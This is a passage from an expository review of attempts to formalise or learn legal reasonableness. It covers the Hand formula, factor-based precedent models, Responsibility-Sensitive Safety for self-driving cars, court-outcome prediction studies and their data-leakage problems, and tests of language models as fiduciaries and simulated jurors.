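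A few real cases are nearly this simple. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) describes a claim against a bank that had paid out on forged cheques. The bank checked the signatures on only a small random sample. Checking every signature would have cost about $125,000 more a year and stopped few extra forgeries, if any, so an appeals court upheld judgment for the bank.

Usually nobody has the figures. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading supporter of the formula, admitted in 1987 that the parties do not ordinarily give them to the jury. Rough estimates may not be enough. If a fall costs $40,000 and the landlord's light would lower the risk by between half a percentage point and one and a half, the light prevents an expected loss of between $200 and $600, and either side could win.

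Hand put no numbers into his own formula. He used it to identify which considerations to compare, then compared them himself. Before stating it, he had reviewed a century of rulings on absent bargees and concluded that they contained no general rule. In applying it, he remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and held that the owner should have had a man aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the man had some excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, since custom might settle that.

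### Value judgements inside the formula

More data would improve the estimate of P, but it would not settle what counts as a loss or a burden, or how much each is worth.

If a precaution costs $300 and lowers someone's chance of dying by 1 in 20,000, leaving it out is negligent only if a life is worth more than $6 million. Accident statistics do not contain the value of a life. Economists can infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks, but someone still has to decide whether courts should use that method and whose payments to count.

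Ordinary injuries raise a similar problem. Damages usually include lost earnings, so the same injury costs more when it happens to somebody rich. If a fall would cost a surgeon $40,000 and a cleaner $20,000, the landlord in the earlier example has to light the surgeon's stair but not the cleaner's. Sheppard points out that richer victims already receive more under tort law, but that the Hand formula makes this worse because the difference also affects whether anyone was careless at all.

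The burden is not neutral either. On the usual reading, B includes only the burden on the person who would take the precaution. Perry (2024), in *Harmful Precautions*, objects that this leaves out the harm that precautions do to other people. If the new stair light keeps a neighbour awake, the formula does not count the neighbour's lost sleep.

The formula also ignores who bears the costs. As Jaeger explains, it treats a $499 loss to one person the same as a $1 loss to each of 499 people. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (Atiq, 2026) calls this a controversial ethical choice and proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person with the highest burden and the person with the highest expected loss. Suppose one person could spend $500 to save a thousand people $1 each. The ordinary formula compares $500 with $1,000 and requires the spending, while Atiq's version would begin by comparing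 $500 with $1.

Some theorists reject the comparison of costs altogether. On the strongest Kantian views, which start from everyone's equal freedom, it is unreasonable to impose a significant risk on people who have not accepted it, however much removing the risk would cost. The formula then no longer includes B, and somebody has to decide which risks are "significant".

Hand anticipated most of this in 1940, when he wrote that weighing these factors "always involves some preference, or choice between incommensurables", meaning things with no common measure. In 2010 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, named his three factors (likelihood, severity and burden) as the primary ones in judging care. Yet Sheppard finds that courts outside Louisiana generally do not ask juries to apply his formula, and lay people seem to give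 more weight to what others usually do than to what a precaution costs. A computer can easily multiply the values, but a programmer who supplies them has made most of the moral decisions before the first case arrives.

### Factors and precedent

Researchers in AI and law instead tried to write down how lawyers argue from earlier cases. Their early programs, HYPO in the 1980s and CATO in the 1990s, dealt with American disputes over trade secrets. CATO described each case as a set of factors, which *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines as stereotypical patterns of fact that favour one side. For example, it helps the defendant if competitors could have discovered the secret by taking the product apart. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) counts thirteen factors for each side.

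*Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) reduces one real case, *Yokana*, to three factors and a result. The summary is drastic, but it makes cases easy to compare. The HYPO program produced arguments in three steps: one side cites a precedent that resembles the new case, the other side points out differences or cites a precedent of its own, and the first side replies.

HYPO could generate arguments for both sides, but it did not establish when a precedent binds a court. The philosopher John Horty later defined this exactly in two ways. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that, under his result model, a new case must be decided the same way as the precedent if it has at least all the factors that supported the winning side and no additional factors against that side. His reason model instead uses the judge's reason for the decision. *Modelling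 and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes this reason as a set of factors favouring the winning side, possibly not all of them, that the judge considers sufficient to outweigh all the factors on the other side. Later courts must respect that ranking of the reason above the opposing factors.

Take the grocery spill, with two factors for each side. It helps the customer that the staff knew about the spill and that the aisle was busy. It helps the store that a warning sign stood beside the spill and that the only cleaner was clearing up broken glass elsewhere. Suppose that in the precedent the staff knew, the aisle was busy and there was a sign. The court found for the customer, and its reason was that the staff knew. Three later cases come to court:

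| Facts of the later case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff knew, busy aisle, no sign | Customer wins | Customer wins |
| Staff knew, quiet aisle, sign | Open | Customer wins |
| Staff knew, busy aisle, sign, cleaner occupied | Open | Open |

The second case is weaker than the precedent because the aisle was quiet, so the precedent does not bind the court under the result model. It does under the reason model, because the earlier court ranked the staff's knowledge above the sign without relying on the busy aisle.

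In the last case, all four factors are present, and the store has a point in its favour that the earlier court never considered. Both models allow either result, and the reason model limits only the reasons the court may give. If the court finds for the store, it can't give the sign as its sole reason, because the earlier court ranked the staff's knowledge higher. It can rely on the cleaner being occupied, either alone or together with the sign. The parties came to court to settle whether broken glass in one aisle excuses oil in another, and neither model helps answer that question.

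Four factors can occur in sixteen combinations. The precedent settles two of them under the result model and four under the reason model, and each new decision settles more. But CATO's twenty-six factors allow about 67 million combinations. Even if some of these are impossible, courts will keep encountering new ones.

People also have to make many judgements before the model can start, such as whether an aisle with five shoppers in it is "busy". Small differences of definition matter. CATO, for example, has one factor for a secret that people could discover by taking the product apart and another for a defendant who actually did so. Each factor also favours the same side in every case. The sign always counts for the store, so the model cannot represent the reversals that Dancy described.

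As an account of precedent, the model correctly leaves the last case open, because the court is free to decide it either way. A judge can use the model to see which cases the earlier decisions leave open, but not to decide them. Researchers have tried to extend it by adding the values that the factors serve. CATO's list of factors is still in use. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, for example, looks for signals inside language models that correspond to those factors.

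### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers have to decide how closely a self-driving car may follow the car in front before a court rules on the question. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-systems company Mobileye, offered a mathematical interpretation of the driver's duty of care, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They wanted a written model because road tests alone would take too long. By their estimate, showing that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

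The model formalises five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. She should not insist on her right of way, and should take care where she can't see far. If she can avoid an accident without causing another, she must. For the first of these, the safe distance behind another car is

d = rt + ½at² + (r + at)²/2b − f²/2m,

or zero if the result is negative. Here r and f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rear car might accelerate by up to a during that time, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most m. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third its braking distance, and the last the distance the front car covers while it stops.

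Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres a second, about 45 mph. Let t be half a second, and let a, b and m be 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then d is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear driver takes a second and a half to respond, the distance rises to about 73 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car will never hit the car in front if, whenever the gap becomes too small, it brakes by at least b once the response time is over. The proof assumes that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than m. The programmer has to choose m, and many cars can brake harder than whatever figure is chosen. With no limit on m, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, so the gap in the example would grow to 65 metres and traffic could not flow normally. A low m lets traffic flow well, but some cars will crash when the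 car in front brakes harder than m.

Choosing m therefore means deciding how much danger to accept for the sake of convenience, much as in the Hand formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers to "some reasonable values". Regulators must therefore still judge what is reasonable, which is the concept the formula was meant to formalise.

The model's designers also used judgement earlier, when they wrote the definitions. They first considered blaming the rear car for every collision from behind, but then imagined a front car that rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it. By common sense the front car is at fault, so they changed the definition. They were testing the mathematics against a sense of fault that they had not written down. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the line the model draws between assertive driving, which it permits, and aggressive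 driving, which it forbids, depends on what a particular society accepts. A later introduction, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), adds that the principles are informal, so somebody has to translate them into mathematics separately for each kind of driving scenario.

The formula also has no term for the purpose of the journey. It gives the same 40 metres whether the passenger is late for a film or, as in Hart's example, bleeding to death on the way to hospital.

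Even so, this is probably the most useful of the three attempts, because it gives the car an answer in time to act on it and makes the trade-off explicit. A human driver also assumes something about how hard the car in front might brake, but nobody can inspect or dispute that assumption beforehand.

### Cheap readings of reasonableness

Following distance suits a formula because a few measurable quantities matter far more than the rest. There are rival accounts of what care in general means, and anyone who wants to automate the test must first choose among them. Sheppard argues that cost will influence the choice. A legislature visibly changes the law when it replaces an awkward rule with one a computer can apply, but a standard already allows several readings, so supporters of the computer-friendly reading can present it as mere interpretation.

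A test based on average conduct is simple to program. A line or two of code could hold a defendant liable if he did not take a precaution that most people take. For driving, the data largely exist. By one estimate that Sheppard cites, a self-driving car gathers more than three terabytes an hour about itself and the drivers around it. Data on other activities have large gaps. Even if somebody has tracked how often the operators of one fairground ride look up at their passengers, a court could learn little from that about the operators of a different ride.

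The Hand formula is nearly as easy to program and works better for rare accidents. If an accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, a $10,000 error in estimating its cost changes the expected loss by only ten cents, though the estimated probability may still be badly wrong.

Neither reading fits American negligence law well. Sheppard reports that no state's model jury instructions mention average conduct. Average conduct is also the wrong standard whenever a whole trade is careless, as the court recognised in the *T.J. Hooper* case. Unlike a fixed rule, an average adjusts as people's behaviour changes. But if drivers start obeying a machine that tells them the average, later averages will mostly reflect the machine's earlier instructions.

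Part of Sheppard's argument is out of date. He wrote in 2021, when Apple's Siri could not set an alarm for "a reasonable time", and he cited a forecast that computers would need decades to approach human skill with meaning and context. Language models now handle such requests easily, so programmers no longer have to reduce "reasonable" to an average to get an answer. This is roughly what Sheppard expected in the long run. He thought better technology would bring the mainstream readings back into favour, though the jury would still lose its role. Programmers are still drawn to the cheapest method, which today may be to ask a general-purpose model what is reasonable, without anyone choosing a reading of the standard.

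### A directive for every situation

Casey and Niblett forecast a more thorough conversion in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, covering every situation. People would receive the command that applies to them when they need it. For example, a legislature might enact "minimise sidewalk injuries", and a shopkeeper would get a message on her phone to clear the snow by 8.40 and put down salt. Kaplow's trade-off between rules and standards depends on rules being expensive to write, so it disappears if a machine can write each additional rule for almost nothing.

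Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* starts from the same technology but predicts the opposite, that lawmakers will have more reason to use standards. Montana once replaced a numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court struck the law down because it did not give drivers enough notice of what it required. An app that predicted what a court would call reasonable, given the road, the weather and the hour, could supply that notice and so remove the main disadvantage of standards.

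A driver might not notice any difference, since her dashboard shows 38 mph under both schemes. Under a micro-directive, 38 is the law, and she has done her duty if she obeys it. Under the other scheme, 38 is a forecast, and a court can still decide that it was too fast because she could see children by the road whom the app could not detect.

Lawmakers write a standard to preserve that power to judge afterwards. Micro-directives replace part of it. They adjust to fog, traffic and empty roads, so they are less crude than a fixed limit of 45. But they do not solve Hart's problem of unforeseen cases, because sensors can detect the circumstances but not what the lawmakers would have wanted in them. A machine instructed only to "minimise sidewalk injuries" could order the sidewalks closed. For its commands to be sensible, somebody has to specify how much shovelling, expense and noise at two in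 the morning is worth one prevented fall. The legislature, or whoever programs the machine, now has to make these value judgements, which the standard left to judges and juries, for everybody at once and before any fall has happened.

*Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) makes a similar argument against *The Legal Singularity*, a 2023 book by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie that looks forward to a legal order in which computers resolve practically any legal question immediately. Markou argues that such a system would only move discretion into the choice of which features to measure, what data to train on, where to set thresholds and how to handle exceptions. He also defends some legal uncertainty because it lets the law adapt to new circumstances, though he accepts that slow and expensive courts do harm.

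Moving discretion from jurors to regulators can make decisions easier to criticise. A regulator who publishes a braking threshold for self-driving cars has made a choice that anyone can examine, whereas jurors seldom explain theirs. But the move is a loss if the people who set the thresholds are not accountable to anyone, or if nobody can reconsider the thresholds when an unforeseen case arises.

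Courts already have ways of combining a rule with a standard. In some American states, breaking a speed limit is negligence in itself, and in others it is only evidence of negligence. Keeping to the limit, however, does not prove that a driver took care. Hand's ruling in the barge case made an exception for an owner whose bargee had a good reason to be ashore. Coenen, in *Rules Against Rulification* (2014), describes cases in which the United States Supreme Court stopped lower courts from turning one of its standards into rules.

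Lawmakers could treat compliance with micro-directives the same way, as evidence but not proof of reasonable care. Drivers would get a clear instruction, but a court could still find that reasonable care required something else. A driver who followed the instruction exactly might therefore still lose her case, which is the uncertainty Casey and Niblett hoped to eliminate.

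## What can a system learn from past decisions?

Anyone who turns reasonable care into a formula has to make most of the value judgements themselves. Machine learning seems to avoid this, because courts have already applied evaluative standards to thousands of cases, and a system can look for patterns in their decisions without anyone defining "reasonable".

### How legal judgment prediction works

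Suppose a developer wants to forecast the outcome of claims by customers who slip in stores. She starts by collecting judgments. Next she turns the facts of each case into inputs. She can pay people to fill in a form for every case, recording how long the spill had been there and whether staff had put up a sign, or she can have a program count the words and short phrases in the text. Common words such as "the" would swamp a simple count, so developers often multiply a word's frequency by

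1 + log₁₀(N/n),

where N is the number of cases and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in all of 10,000 cases keeps its ordinary frequency, while a word found in only ten of them counts four times as much.

Each case's label is its outcome, "liable" or "not liable". A simple program learns a positive or negative weight for each phrase and adds up the weights of the phrases in a case. The developer tests it on cases that courts decided later than any in the training set, because her customers will ask about undecided cases.

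Nothing in this procedure refers to carelessness. If the program works, it is because the text about careless stores differs from the text about careful ones.

### Divorce and dismissal

In the 1990s, Andrew Stranieri, John Zeleznikow and colleagues in Australia built Split-Up, one of the first systems to learn an evaluative standard. Australian courts could divide a divorcing couple's property only in a way that was "just and equitable". The statute listed factors to consider, such as each spouse's contributions and future needs, but didn't assign them weights. With help from family lawyers, the researchers identified 94 relevant factors and arranged them in a tree, so that the answers to narrow questions fed into broader ones. At the top, the system calculated a percentage split from the spouses' relative contributions, their relative needs and the couple's wealth. The researchers wrote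 rules for some branches, and small neural networks learned the others from 103 ordinary Melbourne cases.

Split-Up had very few cases for 94 factors. The tree made learning feasible because each network had to combine only a handful of factors. It also meant that people, rather than Split-Up, determined what justice between spouses depends on. They decided, for example, that future needs mattered, and the networks estimated how much weight judges gave them.

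Canadian courts apply a similar standard to employers. An employer who dismisses an employee without cause generally owes her reasonable notice, or pay in its place, unless the contract validly provides otherwise. Since a 1960 case, *Bardal v. Globe & Mail*, courts have looked mainly at her age, her length of service, the type of job and the availability of similar work. Most of these factors are easy to record in a table, and the answer is a number of months, so notice should suit a statistical model better than most standards do. But when Samuel Dahan and other researchers at Queen's University in Ontario trained language models on case summaries in 2020, their best model came within two months of the court's figure only 69% of the time. They attributed part of the difficulty to inconsistent case law.

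### The Strasbourg studies

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 3 of the Convention forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. "Inhuman" and "degrading" are thick terms, like "cruel". The court publishes its judgments in a standard layout, so a program can easily separate the facts from the legal argument.

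*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) studied 584 judgments about the right to a fair trial, the right to respect for private and family life, and Article 3. The sample had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right half the time. For each right, a program counted the 2,000 most common words and phrases, grouped them into 30 topics, and learned weights much as the slip-and-fall program does. The program predicted the outcome correctly 79% of the time on average and 75% of the time for Article 3. Some of the topics matched known trends in the case law. For example, a topic about long prison sentences counted against finding a violation of Article 3, and the court usually rejects such complaints.

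The factual background predicted the outcome more accurately than the section on the law, 76% to 62%. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for realism, the view that judges respond to more than the stated law. The comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledged, because 162 of the 250 Article 3 cases had no separate section on the law.

In 2020 a group at the University of Groningen repeated the exercise with more cases and nine articles of the Convention, and reached 75% accuracy. Both teams' figures are out of date as a measure of the technology, because they came from simple programs that ignored most of the word order. The studies matter more because their methods revealed three faults that better programs do not fix.

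### Facts written after the decision

The court wrote the facts in these judgments after it had decided the cases. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues note in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that a court that knows the outcome may leave out facts that turned out to be irrelevant and emphasise those that supported its decision. For example, a judge who has found a prison cell degrading will probably mention its broken window. They add that the 2016 data also revealed outcomes more directly, because the input still included some passages in which the court referred to them.

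Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might tailor its account of the facts, but they expected little of this because the court usually relies on facts that national courts have already found, and the parties seldom dispute them. Medvedeva and colleagues tested that assumption using the summaries of complaints that the court sends to the accused government in some cases, often years before it rules. They trained separate models on these summaries and on the later judgments in the same cases.

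Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, report that the best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on facts from the judgments, but only 0.64 on the earlier summaries. For a given outcome,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the model's forecasts of that outcome that were right, and R is the share of cases with that outcome that it identified. Hindsight may not explain the whole drop. The earlier summary gives only the applicant's story, while the judgment also covers the state's reply, so the models had less to go on. But the applicant's lawyer has the same problem when she advises whether to settle.

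Of 171 papers on predicting court decisions, Medvedeva and McBride found only 12 that clearly used information available before the decision. Some of the others reported accuracies of 98% or 99%. Among the papers that used text available before the decision, only one exceeded 70%, reaching 75% on Strasbourg cases. A later study with similar data achieved between 65% and 68%. Two models of the United States Supreme Court that relied on facts coded by experts were correct about 70% of the time.

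### Random tests and surface cues

Researchers have generally tested their models on cases picked at random from the same years as the training cases, so a model may have learned from judgments made after the one it is supposed to forecast. When the Groningen group trained only on older cases and tested on newer ones, average accuracy on the three articles with the most data fell from 77% to between 58% and 68%. Accuracy was lower when the gap in time was wider. At the widest gap, about ten years, there were also far fewer training cases. Over shorter gaps, the amount of data did not explain the drop, because a training set of the same size, mixed across all the years, did nearly as well as the full one.

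The group also tried giving the program only the judges' surnames. It was still right about 65% of the time, although surnames contain nothing about how the state treated anyone. A judge from the accused state always sits on the case, so the surnames help to identify the country, and the judges' terms of office show roughly when the court heard it. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges simply vote according to temperament. The programs that used the text also picked up geography. For the right to life, the phrase "Chechen Republic" counted strongly towards a violation, and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" counted against one.

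Someone who only wants a forecast can use such cues as long as they keep working, but a judge can't, because the name of the country is not a reason for calling a cell degrading. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a language model can reach the correct legal answer by invalid steps, and calls for tests to cover its reasoning and fairness as well as its results.

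### Putting a price on suffering

When the Strasbourg court finds a violation, it can award money for suffering and humiliation. It sets the amount "on an equitable basis", without a published formula. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) built a test from 14,575 judgments that avoids some of the earlier faults. They removed everything the court had written about compensation, trained models on cases up to July 2019, and tested them on cases from December 2021 to March 2026.

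| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always guess the median award in the training cases | €11,006 |
| Decision trees trained on facts in a table (best result) | €9,881 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | €25,438 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to reason through the relevant considerations | €16,266 |

The best model improved on a constant guess by only 10.2%. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since overtaken, did worse than the constant guess. In a case with 195 applicants, the court awarded €7,500 in total. Another language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, predicted €1.5 million, apparently by multiplying a sum per person by the number of applicants.

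Some of this failure lies in predicting amounts of money rather than in judgement. A model could correctly rank one prisoner's suffering above another's without accurately predicting how much more the court would award, and a few very large awards strongly affect the average error. But GPT-5.4 also ranked the cases poorly. On a measure where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation, it scored about 0.25, against 0.53 for the decision trees. It was at a disadvantage here too, because nearly a third of the test cases ended with no award, often for reasons that appear only in the passages the researchers had removed.

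When Pu and colleagues gave two language-model agents the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning about compensation, the average error fell by about half, which shows how much leaked information can improve a model's apparent accuracy. Even without this information, their main results may somewhat overstate accuracy, because the facts came from finished judgments and the models were told which rights the court had found violated.

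### Disputes that leave no label

Most disputes never produce a label. If the customer who slipped accepts a payment from the store before trial, no court decides whether the store took reasonable care. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, note that the vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion. According to Aletras and colleagues, the European Court of Human Rights rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications in 2015 and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Its public database leaves out most of the rejected applications, so researchers cannot train a model on them.

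The missing cases also differ from the ones that courts decide. A store that left oil on the floor for two hours will probably settle, and a customer who slipped ten seconds after a jar broke will probably drop her claim. The disputes that reach judgment tend to lie in between, where each side thinks it might win. A program trained only on those disputes may do badly on easy cases, which are rare in its training data. This matters especially for a cleaning robot, since most of the spills it has to deal with will never lead to a lawsuit.

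Selection could also explain the apparent realism of the Strasbourg judges. Aletras and colleagues suggest that the cases reaching a full judgment may be those in which the law has no clear answer. The judges would then have to rely on the facts, even if they follow the law strictly whenever it is clear.

### Labels that conflict

Inconsistent decisions limit how accurate any forecast can be. Suppose that claimants win 70% of the cases that look the same to a program. The program does best by always forecasting a win, and it is still wrong 30% of the time. If p is the claimant's chance of winning, given everything the program receives, the highest accuracy it can reach is the average, over all cases, of

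max(p, 1 − p).

If p is 0.95 in half the cases and 0.6 in the other half, the limit is 77.5%. A program at that limit could still be useful if it gave accurate probabilities, since an insurer would like to know which claims have close to even odds.

A fuller description of each case may raise the limit on accuracy, because judges who look inconsistent may have been responding to something the program never received. But if two judges would decide the same file differently, more detail won't help. A forecaster can then improve only by finding out which judge will sit, which doesn't help the judge decide the case. A score of 99% on a contested evaluative question should therefore raise suspicion, because it implies that judges almost never disagree about such cases or that the answer has leaked into the input.

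Labels can also differ without anyone making a mistake. Pu and colleagues point out that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts, yet they count €9,000 as an error if the court awarded €7,500. They say that they measure fit with the court's practice, not legal correctness.

### Fiduciary duty

Language models don't have to learn a legal standard from a few hundred labelled cases, because their general training includes a great deal of text about law. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) tested what they had learned about one standard, fiduciary duty. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, company director or investment adviser, must act in the interests of the person they serve.

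Nay started with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed the duty most. He used GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's latest language model, to divide each opinion into steps, each consisting of a situation, an action and the court's view of that action. GPT-3.5 also filtered out unsuitable opinions, leaving just over 500, typically with seven steps each. The models being tested were given the situation and the action, and had to classify the court's view as positive, negative or unsure.

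GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, the release before it 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 only 27%. Always answering "negative" would have scored about 50%. The 2020 model may have scored below that because it often answered "unsure", rather than because it had the law backwards. Nay scored only the steps on which the court had taken a side, so "unsure" was always wrong.

The 78% is also unreliable. GPT-3.5 extracted both the questions and the answers, and paralegals had not finished checking them. The descriptions came from the courts' opinions, so they share the main fault of the Strasbourg facts. One says that a company retirement plan "failed to use its bargaining power" to get cheaper investments, and a reader could guess the court's view from that wording without knowing any fiduciary law. Several steps in the same example seem to repeat the plaintiffs' allegations, which may differ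 from the court's findings.

Posner and Saran still cited these figures in their 2026 review of the field, although the models are now several generations old. The rise from 73% to 78% between two releases suggested that general improvements in language models would carry over to applying this standard, but it does not show how well current models would do. Rerunning the test would not settle the matter, because newer models may have been trained on the opinions, a problem Posner and Saran call contamination. A fair test would need opinions that courts published after the model's training ended, with facts taken from documents filed before the ruling.

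Nay wanted to go beyond forecasting court decisions, and proposed that people use legal standards to instruct AI agents, which are systems that act on somebody's behalf. In his example, a client tells an AI financial adviser to maximise her chance of retiring with a comfortable amount of wealth. The adviser makes her rich on paper, but she can't sell the assets without making their price collapse. She could never list every such problem in advance, so she adds the instruction to "serve as a fiduciary to me", which refers the adviser to a large body of decisions about how fiduciaries may behave.

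Kaplow argued that standards take little work to write but a lot to apply. Nay thinks machines partly reverse this, because training a system to apply a standard takes a lot of work, but the system can then apply it with little further work to situations nobody listed. He also argues that law has an advantage over ordinary moral language, because a court can settle a dispute about what "fiduciary" required.

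A forecasting test alone can't give the proposal enough support. Court records consist mostly of alleged breaches, so an agent would learn a lot about disloyal advisers and much less about good ones, whose clients never sued. An agent that could say exactly what a fiduciary would do might still act differently if its training had rewarded other behaviour. Checking for this would require observing how the agent handles money.

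### A regularity, and a future like the past

*The Un-Modeled World* (Fagan 2022) applies to law two conditions for machine learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The data must contain a regularity that the machine can detect, and that regularity must still hold in later cases. Fagan illustrates the second condition with the board game go. If the champion Ke Jie could change the rules so that players captured pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until its developers retrained it.

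The Strasbourg experiments suggest that decisions under evaluative standards follow some patterns. Models predict outcomes better than chance even from documents written before the ruling, though by a much smaller margin than in the headline scores.

Future cases are a bigger problem, because they may differ from the cases a system learned from. This is called distribution shift, and it can happen without any change in the law. In Pu and colleagues' data, the share of cases with no award rose from 25% in the set used to tune the models to 33% in the set used for the final test, and the share with several applicants rose from 36% to 46%. The same facts may also start to get a different answer. A precaution that was too expensive to expect of a store becomes reasonable when the equipment gets cheaper, and a higher court can overturn a precedent in a day.

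Fagan concludes that machine learning will do well in static areas of law and badly in fast-moving ones. That seems right for systems that learn only from past outcomes. He is also right that human inventiveness makes perfect prediction impossible, but lawyers can't predict perfectly either. A bigger problem is that legislators often choose evaluative standards because they expect circumstances they can't foresee. A language model might handle such circumstances better than the older programs, since it can also process an engineer's report on a new safety device, or an argument about what it is fair to expect now that the device exists. Its accuracy on old cases would not show whether it uses such material well. Developers can retrain a system as courts decide new cases, but there will be no decisions about a store's cleaning robot to learn from when the first claim over one is brought.

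## Do language models judge reasonableness as ordinary people do?

A jury can decide a claim over a store's cleaning robot without any precedents about such robots, because jurors bring their own sense of what is reasonable. Language models may have picked up much the same sense from ordinary people's writing in their training data. To test this, researchers have asked models the questions that earlier experimenters asked people.

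### What people count as reasonable

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked different groups of Americans to estimate the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amount of various everyday and legal quantities. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. For example, people thought that landlords give 28 hours' notice on average before entering a tenant's home, that 35 hours would be ideal, and that 32 is reasonable. For unexpected extra costs on a $10,000 building job, they put the average at $2,500, the ideal at $1,300 and the legally reasonable amount at $1,700. By these participants' standards, a program would be too lenient on builders if it reported average conduct and too strict if it reported the ideal.

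Tobia and colleagues repeated the survey in 2025 with 2,351 people in ten countries, using 33 questions. If the median average, ideal and reasonable answers fell in random order, the reasonable one would be in the middle about a third of the time. In nine of the countries it was in the middle, or tied with another median, on at least 85% of the questions. Ties raise that figure. For example, the American medians for landlord's notice were all 24 hours. Without ties, the share was above half in eight countries and just under half in Lithuania. India was the exception, at 30% even with ties. But the Indian respondents also put the ideal share of schoolchildren who are bullied above the average share, which looks more like a fault in the survey than a real opinion.

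In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) argues that the evidence as a whole favours this intermediate standard over both cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral test.

Jaeger tested the cost-benefit view by asking 99 Americans to act as jurors in four negligence cases. In one, a man suffered burns in a crash with a chemical truck that had no reinforced sides. Reinforced trucks would have prevented an expected $50,000 in harm. Jaeger told some jurors that reinforced trucks cost $25,000 more than ordinary ones, so that the Hand formula required them, and told others that they cost $75,000 more. Some jurors also learned that 10% of companies in the defendant's position would have bought reinforced trucks, and others that 90% would have.

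Each juror gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 10, which Jaeger combined into what he called a 21-point scale. A verdict of no negligence scored 10 minus the confidence rating, and a verdict of negligence scored 11 plus the rating. Scores were 4.98 points higher when 90% of others would have taken the precaution than when 10% would, and the share of negligence verdicts rose from 49% to 77%. The cost of the precaution changed the score by only 1.1 points, a difference that chance could explain.

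Tobia and colleagues point out that defenders of the Hand formula could object to the experiment's jury instruction, which defined negligence as "the lack of ordinary care", because "ordinary" suggests custom. But real jury instructions use such language too. The result also depends on who is judging. When Jaeger tried his cases on a small class of graduate students in law and economics, nearly all decided by cost. Even among the 99 lay jurors, only 19 decided all four cases purely by custom and five purely by cost.

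### Simulated jurors

Asking a chatbot to define reasonable care would show little about lay opinion, because its training data include legal textbooks. It may also tailor its answer to what the questioner seems to expect. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, dealt with this by running randomised trials on language models. Each session run through a model's programming interface starts with no memory of the others. Arbel could therefore randomly assign thousands of sessions to different versions of a story and compare the average answers, as if each session were a new person. No session could adjust its answer to fit the answer given to another version.

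In one run of each trial, every simulated respondent also had a persona. One prompt told the model to answer as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education who owns her home and leans Democrat. Arbel ran the trials again without personas to see what difference they made. The eight models he used gave nearly 10,000 answers in total. Four were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4-Fast), three Chinese (Qwen 3 Max, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2) and one French (Mistral Medium).

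For negligence, Arbel used Jaeger's design with seven of the models and 99 personas. The table shows how many points each change added to the negligence score.

| Change to the case | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution, not 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| The precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, not more | 1.1 (not significant) | 4.41 | 6.75 |

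When assigned personas, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave custom more weight than cost, as people do. Arbel argues that a model repeating legal textbooks would have given cost more weight, so the models must have learned from how people talk about carelessness.

That is plausible, but the trial can't establish it. Jaeger published his cases and results in 2021, so the models may have been trained on them. Separate sessions keep a model from comparing versions of a case, but not from drawing on what it learned about the experiment in training. Arbel concedes that he can't rule this out. The objection about "ordinary care" also applies to Arbel's trial, because he followed Jaeger's design closely.

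His trial on consent used a more surprising finding by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the product to charity. The clerk lies either about what the product is, passing off a camera as a bicycle, or about the points, which the purchase will not earn. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer (6.31 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale), yet they thought the customer had consented more fully when the lie was about the points (4.72 against 3.68). One would expect the lie that mattered more to undermine consent more.

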